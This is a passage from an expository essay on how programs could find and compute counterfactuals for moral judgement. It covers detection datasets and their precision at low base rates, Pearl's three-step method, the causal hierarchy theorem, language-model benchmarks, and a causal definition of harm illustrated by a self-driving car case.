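| Conditional | "If Priya had braked, she would have stayed on the road." | "If Priya had a camera running, the police will want the film." |
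| "Could have" | "Tom could have parked on level ground." | "Tom could have left the handbrake off." |
| "Almost" | "The van almost hit a cyclist." | "The repairs took almost a week." |
| Negation | "Tom did not go back." | "Tom did not fail to hear the alarm." |
| Wish | "Priya wishes she had braked." | "Priya wishes to make a claim." |

"Could have" is especially awkward because its meaning depends on context. "Tom could have left the handbrake off" usually means that perhaps he did, but in an article about how careful he was, it might mean that he had the chance and did not take it.

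Negation can also report something that did happen. *Negation in narrative*, a study of why storytellers mention what didn't happen, gives the example "I don't see how she got in", which presupposes that she got in. "Didn't go to sleep" mentions an event that didn't happen, but it also implies that somebody stayed awake.

Conditionals can mislead in a similar way. *BUT-FIT at SemEval-2020 Task 5* (2020) notes that the "if" part of a counterfactual need not be false. Suppose an investigator writes, "If Tom had left the handbrake off, the van would have rolled exactly as it did." She is offering evidence that he did leave it off, but a program that assumed the "if" part was false would record the opposite.

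Other sentences express a counterfactual without any of the usual words. *I Wish I Would Have Loved This One, But I Didn't* (O'Neill, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2021) lists six grammatical forms of counterfactual. One replaces "if" with a change of word order, as in "Had I listened to your advice, I may have got the job." Another puts the unrealised condition into a short phrase, as in "I would have been happier without John."

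Instead of looking for particular sentence forms, researchers have also tried event factuality annotation, which marks whether each event in a text happened, according to that text. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labels 112,276 events as facts, possibilities or impossibilities. The task was difficult for both specially trained models and large language models. Information about who took part in an event and how it related to other events helped the specially trained models but not the large language models. Zhang and colleagues' status label in MOKA is a version of the same idea.

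Factuality labels would help a program avoid recording that Priya braked, but they mark only whether an event happened, not whether it could have happened. "The van did not stop" and "the van did not fly" both report an event that did not occur, and only the first helps in judging Tom. Someone still has to separate the events that could have happened from those that could not.

In 1988, the literary scholar Gerald Prince introduced the term "disnarrated" for events that do not happen but that a narrative mentions in a negative or hypothetical form. Priya's braking is disnarrated, but the child on the pavement is not, because the report never mentions a child.

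Authors usually include the disnarrated for a reason, such as building suspense or showing what a character hopes for. A collection drawn from novels would therefore contain the possibilities that make a good story. Authors can also create suspense without mentioning the unrealised event. *Gerald Prince and the Fascination of What Doesn't Happen* discusses Prince's contrast between "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the dog's mat". The second sentence makes readers expect a fight, although it contains no word for one.

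### Tests of counterfactual detection

Counterfactual detection is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains a counterfactual. *Topic-aware Causal Intervention for Counterfactual Detection* (2024) names two common datasets for it, one from news and one from product reviews.

The news dataset comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test their language programs on the same data. For *SemEval-2020 Task 5*, Yang, Obadinma and colleagues (2020) searched news about finance, politics and healthcare for wording likely to signal a counterfactual, such as "if" followed by a past-tense verb and then a word like "would", and found more than 60,000 candidates. Five crowd workers judged each one. The organisers kept a sentence as a counterfactual only if all five agreed, and as a non-counterfactual if at least four did. The final set has 20,000 sentences, of which 2,192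 (11%) are counterfactual.

Recall is the share of counterfactual sentences that a program finds, and precision is the share of its finds that are correct. A simple program that learned from word counts had a recall of 11.5% and a precision of 69.7%, for an F1 of 19.7. The winning team combined three language models of the time and had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 90.0%, for an F1 of 90.9. This difference shows that the task requires much more than spotting single words.

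The best programs still relied too heavily on wording. They missed the counterfactual "if I were asked to, I would be happy to talk to anyone", probably because "were … to" usually appears in sentences that are not counterfactual. They also wrongly labelled as counterfactual a sentence saying that companies such as Pfizer might invest more in the United States if they had their tax homes abroad. It contains "if", "had" and "might", but the organisers read it as an open possibility.

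In a second task, programs had to mark each counterfactual's antecedent, which is the event that did not happen, and its consequent, which is what would have followed. The pair is valuable because it links an unrealised event to its result. In one sentence from the dataset, delivery numbers would have been high if the military had not imposed restrictions. A program can infer from this that the restrictions kept deliveries down.

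The best team reached an F1 of 88.2 for overlap with the correct passages, but it matched their boundaries exactly in only 57.5% of cases. Yang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to unimportant phrases at the edges. A bigger problem for moral knowledge is that 14% of the 5,501 sentences in this task had no consequent, so a program could learn from them what someone might have done but not what difference it would have made.

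Even a perfect detector would collect many counterfactuals that don't help judge anyone. "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", an example that Yang and colleagues take from the philosopher David Lewis, does not describe an option that anyone had. Others present one side of an argument, such as officials' claim in the dataset that they could have prevented the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers if they had had the authority to shut down firms like it. They may be right, but they had an interest in saying so. A program should therefore record who made each counterfactual claim.

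The review dataset, by O'Neill and colleagues, covers English, German and Japanese. Professional linguists supervised the labelling, and two linguists fully agreed on at least 90% of the sentences.

| Set of review sentences | Sentences | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| English, with a clue phrase | 5,023 | 18.9% |
| English, without a clue phrase | 4,977 | 1.5% |
| German, with a clue phrase | 7,000 | 69.1% |
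| Japanese, with a clue phrase | 7,000 | 9.5% |

The researchers wrote the lists of clue phrases by hand, with 29 phrases for English, 27 for German and 70 for Japanese. The German phrases were much better signs than the English ones that a sentence described something that could have happened but did not. The Japanese list is longer partly because people can write the same phrase in several scripts, and its phrases were still often misleading. Translating the English examples by machine produced poor detectors for German and Japanese, so anyone covering a new language probably has to start again with people who speak it.

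Searching by clue phrase can miss most counterfactuals, because most sentences contain no clue phrase and even the 1.5% rate in the second row of the table adds up. If 500 out of 10,000 review sentences contained a clue phrase, then at the rates in the table, those 500 would include about 95 counterfactuals, and the search would miss about 145 in the other 9,500. The number missed may be lower, because O'Neill and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that resembled the ones with clue phrases. But most other collections also start from such a search, so they may not cover the ways people usually express counterfactuals.

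Recent language models can do the task without training examples, though not perfectly. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, tested ten of them on 809 of the review sentences. Accuracy ranged from 79.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 90.1% for Qwen3.6-27B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 84.8%. The best program that compared embeddings with labelled examples reached 93.0%. The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so these may not be the best results available.

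The comparison partly measures access to the labelling rules, because the embedding program could look up similar labelled sentences and the language models could not. For example, one reviewer wrote, "Would be great to have on my tablet instead of carrying the book." Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled this a counterfactual because the reviewer did not have the book on a tablet. The annotators did not, because they excluded wishes about the future. Both readings are sensible, and a fuller definition in the prompt might remove some of these errors.

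Cost also matters when searching millions of pages. On the full set of 37 language tasks, including counterfactual detection, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $154, while an embedding model with almost the same overall score cost 11 cents. For a large search, it would make sense to run the cheaper model on everything and send only the doubtful sentences to the expensive one.

### How rarity ruins precision

These scores come from collections where counterfactuals are unusually common. Earlier work on social media, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, found that only about 1–2% of sentences in a random sample are counterfactual. The test scores therefore make a detector look much more useful than it is.

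Suppose a program reads 100,000 sentences, of which 1% are counterfactual. It finds 80% of the counterfactuals and wrongly picks out 2% of the other sentences:

- Counterfactual sentences: 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000
- Correct finds: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800
- False finds: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980
- Precision: 800 / (800 + 1,980) = 29%

So seven out of ten sentences the program identifies as counterfactuals are not counterfactuals, although it misidentifies only 2% of ordinary sentences. Ordinary sentences are so common that this 2% outnumbers all the counterfactuals.

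By the same calculation, the SemEval winner mislabeled about 75 of the 6,262 non-counterfactual test sentences, or 1.2%.

| Program, reading 100,000 sentences | Correct finds | False finds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 2% false positives | 800 | 1,980 | 29% |
| SemEval winner's rates | 919 | about 1,190 | 44% |
| Right 90% of the time on both kinds of sentence | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |

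The winner's precision falls from 90% to 44% with no change in the program. This estimate may be too low, since the organisers picked the non-counterfactual test sentences because they looked like counterfactuals, and most newspaper sentences would be easier to reject. But the test also left out counterfactuals that the search patterns missed and those on which the crowd workers disagreed, which could make the estimate too high.

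To reach 90% precision while still finding 800 counterfactuals, a program could make only about 89 false finds, fewer than one per thousand ordinary sentences. A stricter program would come closer to that precision but also miss more counterfactuals. Searching for clue phrases first raises the share of counterfactuals in what the program reads but, as described above, misses those that contain none of the phrases.

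A precision of 29% can still be useful if people check the results. They would read 2,780 sentences instead of 100,000 and find 800 real counterfactuals. That would be a reasonable way to build a modest collection, but it requires some of the human labour that extraction was supposed to save.

### Texts that record what did not happen

A builder can avoid much of this problem by choosing texts whose writers had a reason to describe events that could have happened but did not. Gordon and Van Durme point out that reporting bias varies between kinds of text, so each of these sources has its own gaps.

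Near-miss reports describe accidents that almost happened. A nurse might report that she was about to inject the wrong drug when a colleague noticed the label. Her report is useful because it describes both the harm that could have happened and what prevented it. Aviation has large collections of such reports, including one that NASA runs for American pilots and air traffic controllers.

People report a near miss only if they notice it and are willing to report it. A nurse who expects to lose her job for reporting one may keep quiet. A hospital with many reports may therefore have more honest staff rather than more dangerous ones, so a program shouldn't treat the number of reports as a measure of risk. The reports also mostly describe harms that people avoided, and contain much less about good things that someone could have done but did not, such as visiting a lonely patient.

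Court opinions come closest to what a program needs. In a negligence case, a judge usually has to consider what a careful person would have done in the defendant's place, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the owner of the parked car sued Tom, the opinion might discuss whether Tom could have heard the alarm, how he should have responded, and whether a properly applied handbrake would have held the van. Such an opinion would cover the agent, an option, the conditions for it and its consequences, with reasons for each.

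But most disputes never produce a published opinion, because the parties settle or nobody sues. In the rest, lawyers raise the alternatives that help their clients. The law also excludes some alternatives. English and American law, for example, generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, so a program that learned from court opinions would have few examples in which a passer-by could have pulled a drowning man out of a canal.

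Courtroom argument also contains hypotheticals, invented variations on the case at hand that judges use to test how far a proposed rule reaches. If a case is about whether the police may search a motor home without a warrant, a judge might ask whether the answer would change if the motor home had no wheels or were a tent. In 1989, Edwina Rissland, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, analysed examples of hypotheticals from arguments before the US Supreme Court.

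Hypotheticals are valuable because they often change one fact and leave the others alone, which shows whether that fact matters. But judges choose them to test a rule, so they favour borderline and extreme cases. A lawyer may also avoid giving a clear answer, which leaves the program with a question but no verdict. And a hypothetical need not be something that could have happened to the people in the case; for example, they may never have had the option of using a tent.

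Researchers could do more with legal and medical texts. Zhao and colleagues found that tests of causal reasoning in language models, including counterfactual tests, mostly use Wikipedia, news and general-knowledge questions. Few use clinical records or legal case documents, where people regularly have to work out what else could have been done.

Advice can supply some of the events that other texts leave out. A driving manual might include the advice to turn your wheels towards the kerb when you park facing downhill. This isn't in the report about Mill Lane, but a program that connected the two texts could add it to Tom's options. Advice also tends to concern things that people can actually do, so it would rarely suggest possibilities like kangaroos having no tails.

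People give advice about what others forget or get wrong, so they leave out whatever seems too obvious. No driving manual includes an instruction to stay in the car while it is moving. Advice also describes general kinds of situation, so the program has to check that it fits the particular case. Turning the wheels would have done little for Tom if Mill Lane had no kerb. Many manuals also give the recommended action without the consequences of doing something else.

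People who write about a regret describe what they could have done differently on a particular occasion, as in "I should have gone back when I heard the alarm." They usually know what options they had, which an outsider may not. Product reviews contain many small regrets, and O'Neill and colleagues give the example "I would have been better off not reading this." Some counterfactuals are too vague to use, and Yang and colleagues describe a large share of the counterfactuals in an earlier collection of tweets as open-ended and vague.

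Hindsight is a more serious problem. After the accident, Tom may write that he should obviously have gone back, even if the alarm had gone off falsely every day for a month and ignoring it had seemed reasonable. A program that accepted that statement would judge him by information he did not have when he ignored the alarm.

People also regret bad outcomes much more than bad risks that turn out fine. If Priya had hit a child when she swerved, she might think about it for the rest of her life, and write about it. A driver who swerves onto an empty pavement may soon forget it, so accounts of regret will contain few choices that were just as dangerous but happened to end well.

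## Working out what would have happened instead

A program may be given the fact that Priya could have braked, but not whether braking would have worked. In Moral Stories, crowd workers wrote a consequence for each action, but nobody does this for most real events. For those events, the program has to infer the missing outcome from whatever information it has about cars, roads and drivers.

The verdict depends on whether Priya would have stopped in time on that particular Tuesday, when the road may have been icy. Knowing what usually happens is not enough to determine this, even if nine in ten drivers who brake on Mill Lane stop in time.

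### Pearl's three steps

The standard method comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he calls counterfactuals "the building blocks of scientific thinking as well as legal and moral reasoning". His method needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give such a model four parts. A very small one for Mill Lane might look like this:

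| Part | Mill Lane |
|---|---|
| Background variables, whose causes lie outside the model | Whether the road is icy |
| Endogenous variables, which the model explains | Whether Priya brakes, swerves and misses the van |
| A function for each endogenous variable | For example, she misses the van if she swerves, or if she brakes and the road is not icy |
| Probabilities for the background variables | A 10% chance of ice |

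Suppose the driver behind Priya braked hard and slid into a hedge. On that hill, drivers who brake hard slide 80% of the time on ice and 5% of the time on a dry road. The program can now work out what would have happened if Priya had braked:

1. Infer the unobserved factors. Ice and a slide occur together with probability 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and a dry road and a slide with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Given that the other driver slid, the chance of ice is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. Pearl calls this step abduction.
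2. Change the action. The program sets "Priya brakes" to true and "Priya swerves" to false, and ignores whatever made her swerve. It leaves the 64% chance of ice alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. Braking works only if the road is not icy, so the chance that she would have missed the van is 36%.

Without step 1, the program would have put her chance at 90% and might have blamed her for swerving. In symbols, the calculation is:

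P(Yₓ = y | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) · [Yₓ(u) = y]

Here *e* is the evidence, *u* is one possible setting of the background variables, and Yₓ(u) is the outcome in that setting when the action is set to *x*. The square brackets equal 1 if that outcome is *y* and 0 otherwise.

Setting the action directly in step 2 also avoids a common mistake, because it keeps everything else about Priya the same. If careful drivers tend to brake and careless ones tend to swerve, a program that instead looked up what happened to drivers who braked would be comparing her with more careful people.

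### Terror bombing and tactical bombing

The logic programs described earlier relied on a counterfactual test to tell a means from a side effect. In *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking with Application to Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya carry out that test using a version of Pearl's steps with logical rules instead of probabilities. One of their examples compares two ways of ending a war. In terror bombing, a country bombs a civilian target so that the deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender. In tactical bombing, it bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. The doctrine of double effect forbids terror bombing and permits tactical bombing.

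Their rules, with the names spelled out, are as follows:

| Terror bombing | Tactical bombing |
|---|---|
| `end_war` if `terrorise_civilians` | `end_war` if `hit_military_target` |
| `terrorise_civilians` if `kill_civilians` | `hit_military_target` if `tactical_bombing` |
| `kill_civilians` if `hit_civilian_target` | `kill_civilians` if `tactical_bombing` |
| `hit_civilian_target` if `terror_bombing` | |

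The program checks the claim "If civilians had not been killed, the war would not have ended."

1. It looks for an explanation of what happened, which is that civilians died and the war ended. In the left-hand column the only explanation is `terror_bombing`, and in the right-hand column it is `tactical_bombing`.
2. It switches off the rule that leads to `kill_civilians` and sets `kill_civilians` to false. The bombing itself still takes place.
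3. It checks whether `end_war` still follows. In terror bombing it does not, because the only route to the end of the war runs through the deaths. In tactical bombing it does, through the military target.

The claim is therefore true of terror bombing, where the deaths are a means, and false of tactical bombing, where they are a side effect, as the doctrine requires.

The first step can produce more than one explanation. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* gives the example of a forest fire during a storm. Lightning alone may have started it, or a camper may also have lit a barbecue. Without the lightning, the forest would have survived if there was no barbecue, but burned anyway if there was one. Their program picks one explanation, usually the one that assumes least, so it would conclude that the lightning made the difference. It could instead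 have kept both explanations and weighted them by probability, which seems fairer when the choice decides whether a camper is to blame.

The test can also give the wrong verdict when an outcome has two sufficient causes. Suppose the civilian target contains a weapons factory whose loss alone would have ended the war. The war would then have ended without the deaths, so the program would classify them as a side effect, even if the crew chose the target to spread terror. In a related case, two allied countries bomb civilians together. Pereira and Saptawijaya handle it by removing the deaths that both countries caused. But somebody has to notice that the causes belong together, in addition to writing the rules.

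### Why frequencies cannot settle the answer

Even perfect records of what happened, with no reporting bias, would leave some counterfactuals open, though learning the rules from records would be much easier. A program could read a million accounts of people who gave or withheld a warning and count what followed.

Suppose 1,000 walkers set out for a mountain hut, each on a different day. A warden tosses a coin to decide whether to warn each walker about falling rocks. She warns 500 of them, and 250 of those die. Of the 500 she does not warn, 250 also die. Let *U* be a background variable that is 1 on half of the days and 0 on the others, as if by the toss of a fair coin. At least two models fit these figures:

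- Model A: death = *U*. Every walker ignores the warden and takes the lower path, and rocks fall on it when *U* is 1.
- Model B: death = warning XOR *U*. XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. Walkers take the lower path unless the warden warns them, in which case they take the upper one. Rocks fall on the lower path when *U* is 1 and on the upper path when *U* is 0.

| Warden's action and background | Model A | Model B |
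|---|---|---|
| No warning, *U* = 0 | Lives | Lives |
| No warning, *U* = 1 | Dies | Dies |
| Warning, *U* = 0 | Lives | Dies |
| Warning, *U* = 1 | Dies | Lives |

In both models, half of the walkers who get a warning die, and so do half of those who don't. Suppose Sam got no warning and died. Both models imply that *U* was 1 that day. If the program changes "no warning" to "warning" and recomputes, Model A gives 1, so Sam would have died anyway. Model B gives 1 XOR 1 = 0, so a warning would have saved him.

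Data from a million more walkers would not show which model is right, because both predict the same death rates however many people take part. A better experiment would not help either, because the warden already chooses at random whom to warn. To find out, she would have to send Sam up the mountain twice on the same day, once with a warning and once without. The figures also fit any mixture of the two models. For example, if half of the walkers heed warnings and half ignore them, there is a 50% chance that a warning would have saved Sam.

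If Sam's family say that the warden's silence caused his death, they are right under Model B and wrong under Model A. She may be equally careless in both cases, because she could not have known which path the rocks would hit, but people often judge carelessness more harshly when it kills somebody.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The walkers are an instance of a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. The technical-report version of *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* includes an invented drug for which the layers give very different answers:

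| Layer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What share of patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Doing | What share would survive if everybody had to take it, and if nobody could? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | Of the patients who died without the drug, what share would have lived with it? | 2.2% |

The drug kills every patient who lacks a natural resistance to the disease. It looks good at the first layer because doctors usually give it to patients with a particular symptom, and only people with the resistance have that symptom. An experiment that assigned the drug at random would show that it does harm on average. No experiment could produce the last figure directly, because nobody can bring the dead patients back and treat them. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate it only because they invented the equations.

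Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost all structural causal models, information from one layer does not determine the answers at the layers above it. "Almost all" means roughly that a model drawn at random would practically never be an exception. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that, in general, you can find two models that give the same answers about every intervention but different answers to counterfactual questions about what would have happened.

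Experimental results can sometimes determine what would have happened instead, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes. If all 500 walkers without a warning had died and all 500 with one had lived, the only model that fits is one in which the warning saves everybody, including Sam. But without further assumptions, observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention.

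### Assumptions that restore an answer

According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's framework, computing a counterfactual probability requires knowing either the structural equations or some of their properties. The most direct solution is therefore to learn about the mechanism. A record of which path each walker took would have shown whether warned walkers go up or stay down, which would have ruled out one of the two models.

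When nobody has observed the mechanism, an assumption about the direction of an effect can help. If we assume that a warning never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, Model B is impossible. Since equal numbers died in the two groups, the warning cannot have saved anybody either, so Sam would have died anyway.

The same assumption is more informative when the death rates differ. Suppose 250 of the 500 unwarned walkers die but only 100 of the 500 warned ones. At most 100 in every 500 walkers can be people who die with or without a warning. So a warning would have saved at least 150 of the 250 unwarned dead, or 60%, and it might have saved all 250 if warnings caused all 100 deaths among the warned. If warnings never kill, a warning would have saved exactly 60%. A court deciding whether a warning would probably have saved Sam could use either result.

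A third kind of assumption concerns the form of the equation. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, show that a counterfactual has a definite answer if the equation is known and each outcome, given the action, corresponds to only one value of the background factor. For example, suppose the depth of water in a kitchen follows this equation:

depth = 2 × hours of delay + *u*

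The delay is how long Nadia keeps the ladder after the storm begins, and *u* covers everything else, such as the state of the gutters. If she keeps it for 5 hours and the water reaches 13 cm, then *u* = 13 − 10 = 3. If she had returned it after 1 hour, the depth would have been 2 + 3 = 5 cm.

To work out what would have happened instead, the program has to know which equation is true as well as the value of *U*. In the mountain example, anyone who knows whether Sam got a warning and whether he died can recover *U* under both models, but the two models still give different answers.

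These assumptions don't come from the counts, and they can be wrong. For example, a warning might make a nervous walker run and fall. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* mentions expert or background knowledge as a common justification for causal assumptions. Relying on experts means again depending on the people whom automatic collection was meant to replace.

However, text may supply some of this knowledge. The theorem concerns data about what happens, such as the warden's counts, but a book can also contain explanations, such as "walkers who hear about the rocks take the upper path". If the writer is right, a program that reads this sentence learns something about the mechanism that it could not learn from any number of death records.

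### Asking a language model for the outcome

Language models are trained on many such explanations, so a builder can describe what happened, state the change and ask for the outcome. The model then writes a probable continuation of the prompt. It may draw on training text about ice and brakes, but this process does not guarantee that it will infer the unobserved factors or hold fixed whatever the new action does not affect.

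Qin, Bosselut and colleagues published TimeTravel, an early dataset for this task, in 2019. A program receives a short story and a change to one event, and has to rewrite what follows. If Priya brakes instead of swerving, her car should no longer be on the pavement, but the van should still be rolling and Tom should still have ignored the alarm. Rewriting tests for two errors, changing too little and inventing a new story. Even a believable ending may not be what would have happened, because several different hidden causes could explain the original story.

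This is different from asking counterfactual questions about the language model itself, such as what it would have written in reply to a different prompt, though the two are easy to confuse. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that for questions about the model, the differences between the three layers disappear, at least when the prompt is the only thing held fixed. You can answer those questions by running the model on the other prompt, but you can't rerun Tuesday's events on Mill Lane to find out what would have happened.

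### Models trained to infer a hidden factor

Miller and colleagues tested whether a neural network can learn the three steps from examples. They used numbers instead of stories, so that every question had a correct answer. Each prompt contained pairs of numbers that followed one equation of this form:

*y* = *βx* + *u*

The prompt then pointed to one of the pairs and gave a new value of *x*. To predict the new *y*, the network had to estimate *β* from all the pairs, work out *u* for the chosen pair, and combine both with the new *x*. The kitchen calculation has the same form, except that the 2 was given.

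The researchers trained a 12-layer model with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and three older kinds of network with 3 layers each. All four could do the task on 100 new sequences, but the GPT-2 model made the smallest errors and needed the fewest examples. When the researchers removed its attention layers, which let a model copy information from earlier in the prompt, extra examples no longer helped. Spreading the same eight attention heads, the units that do this copying, over more layers reduced the error, as did more varied training data.

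In another test, the networks were given data on how populations of predators and prey changed over time. They then had to work out how the populations would have changed over the whole period from a different starting point, with the same random disturbances. The oldest design had the lowest error and GPT-2 the highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

These results show that ordinary training can produce a network that infers a hidden factor and carries it over to a changed situation. But all the main training sequences had the same causal structure, so the training supplied the assumption needed to reach a definite answer. Everyday stories don't follow a fixed equation. Miller and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge using only small models and artificial data.

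### Predicting the effects of policies

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested much larger models on 40 real policies whose effects economists and social scientists had already measured. Some of these effects are what most people would expect, such as people using more health care when a government extends health insurance. Others are surprising, such as when daycare centres introduced fines for late pickup and more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

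Some questions were only about whether a stated effect had occurred. Harder "direction" questions were about whether something rose, fell or did not change significantly. Each of four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, which gave 8,000 answers.

| Questions answered correctly | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.6% | 74.7% | 79.8% | 96.3% |
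| Direction questions | 51.7% | 61.7% | 69.6% | 94.3% |
| Direction questions with surprising answers | 43.2% | 64.8% | 73.5% | 94.5% |

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on accuracy. On the direction questions, the models together scored 72.0% when asked plainly and 93.1% when asked to think step by step. When the prompt falsely claimed that analysts had found no effect, the models scored 34.2%, about the level of guessing. Taking the majority of the ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes.

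The study's main claim is that models struggle to overcome intuition. Thinking step by step improved accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on unsurprising direction questions but by only 13.8 points on surprising ones. However, the models did about equally well on both kinds overall (68.2% on unsurprising and 69.0% on surprising). Accuracy varied far more between individual cases, and the models got the daycare fines right only 39% of the time. The labels are also uncertain, since one person assigned them and three others who checked them agreed only moderately well.

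The test has a more basic limit when it is used for judging what somebody should have done. Economists measure average effects, which belong to the layer of doing. A model can correctly predict that fines make parents later on average but be unable to determine whether a particular father would have come on time without the fine.

### Longer chains of consequences

Zhao and colleagues point out that advanced language models do very well on CRASS, a common test of counterfactual reasoning. But each CRASS question changes a single fact in a simple setting, while real cases may involve long accounts, several interacting events and unobserved factors.

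*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Most of the material comes from websites where people discuss imaginary science and alternative history. Of the questions, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both.

Such questions have no single correct answer, so a language model, GPT-5.4, scored the explanations in two ways. For the process score, it broke each answer into a chain of causes and effects and measured the share of links the answer supported. For the rubric score, it rated the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the imagined change and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

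| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Wang and colleagues also examined the faults in answers that scored below 60. The most common fault in every model was a missing or unsupported link between a cause and its supposed effect, found in 49.3% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 59.9–70.3% of the other models'. Some answers also drifted from the imagined change back towards the real world, including 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30.3–38.8% of the others'. Drift is especially harmful for moral judgement, because a model that begins with Priya braking but has her on the pavement again halfway through is no longer describing the alternative.

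Wang and colleagues stress that their scores measure how well an answer holds together, not whether its causal claims are true, so GPT-5.5's 64.6 is not the percentage of answers it got right. A consistent account of a false mechanism could score well, and a short correct answer could lose marks for leaving out steps. The comparison includes no answers written by people, so it is hard to tell how low these scores are.

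The scoring seems fairly reliable. The final scores GPT-5.4 gave correlated at 0.83 with human ratings, compared with 0.94 between human raters. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge produced the same ranking, so GPT-5.5 did not come first merely because a related model was marking it. Answers that just restated the question earned only 6.0 points. A prompt that guided GPT-5.5 through the causal reasoning raised its final score by 2.6 points, a much smaller gain than step-by-step thinking brought on the policy questions.

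The newest models tested in either 2026 study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may understate what the best current models can do.

The same six models did considerably better on CounterBench, which specifies the causal structure and requires a definite answer, scoring between 76.7% and 85.7%. But once the equations are available, an ordinary program can carry out Pearl's three steps without mistakes. So it may make sense to have a language model write the equations and a conventional program do the calculation. For Mill Lane, the model would write that braking fails on ice and estimate how often cars slide there, and somebody who knows the hill could correct either statement before the program judged Priya.

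## Choosing which alternatives bear on a moral judgement

A program that can work out what would have happened if Priya had braked can do the same for any other action it can describe, such as sounding her horn, driving straight on into the van, or taking the bus that morning. Swerving onto a pavement looks reckless compared with braking on a dry road, but sensible compared with driving into the van. The choice of alternatives can therefore determine the verdict before the program has computed any outcomes.

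Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, illustrate this selection problem with a student who failed a test. She would have passed if she had drunk less the night before, if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if the Earth's gravity had weakened. All three claims may be true, but only the first is useful to her, and the equations of a causal model give no reason to prefer it. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg points out that a counterfactual explanation of any event could in principle go back to the Big Bang.

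### A car that injures its passenger

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, show how much depends on the choice of alternatives. In their main example, a self-driving car on a motorway detects a stationary car in its path. It could alert Bob, who is at the wheel, but he would need 10 seconds to take over and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. Bob says the car harmed him, and that he would have avoided both crashes if it had alerted him.

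Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for Bob. Here 1 means no injury, 0.5 means the injuries from the fence, and 0 means those from the collision. They also set a default utility, *d*, which is the standard for judging whether he has done badly. An action harms somebody if it meets two conditions:

- H1: The person's actual utility is below the default.
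- H2: Taking this action rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The action *strictly* harms the person if it also meets a third:

- H3: The alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off.

"Caused" in H2 has a technical meaning, which lets a program keep some facts as they actually were while it changes the action. Bob's car never hit the stationary one, because it hit the fence first. If the program keeps that fact and removes the turn into the fence, Bob has no injuries, so H2 holds. One reason to allow this is that a simpler test, which only compares the outcomes with and without an event, fails in other cases. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the simpler test implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

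The verdict on Bob's car depends on the list of options and on the default:

| Options open to the car | Default for Bob | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the fence, or do nothing | No injury (1) | Harm, but not strict harm |
| The same, or alert Bob, who avoids the crash | No injury (1) | Strict harm |
| Either list | The fence injuries (0.5) | No harm |

Beckers and colleagues discuss the first two rows. The manufacturer can accept the first and argue that the harm was justified because the only alternative was worse. Bob insists on the second. The third row follows from H1, since 0.5 is not below 0.5. A manufacturer might defend it by saying that nobody so close to a crash can expect to escape unhurt.

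Neither list includes braking. At 110 km/h a car covers about 240 metres in eight seconds, and on a dry road it can usually stop in less than half that distance. If the brakes were working and the crash was eight seconds away, braking would have spared Bob, and leaving it out changes the verdict in the manufacturer's favour.

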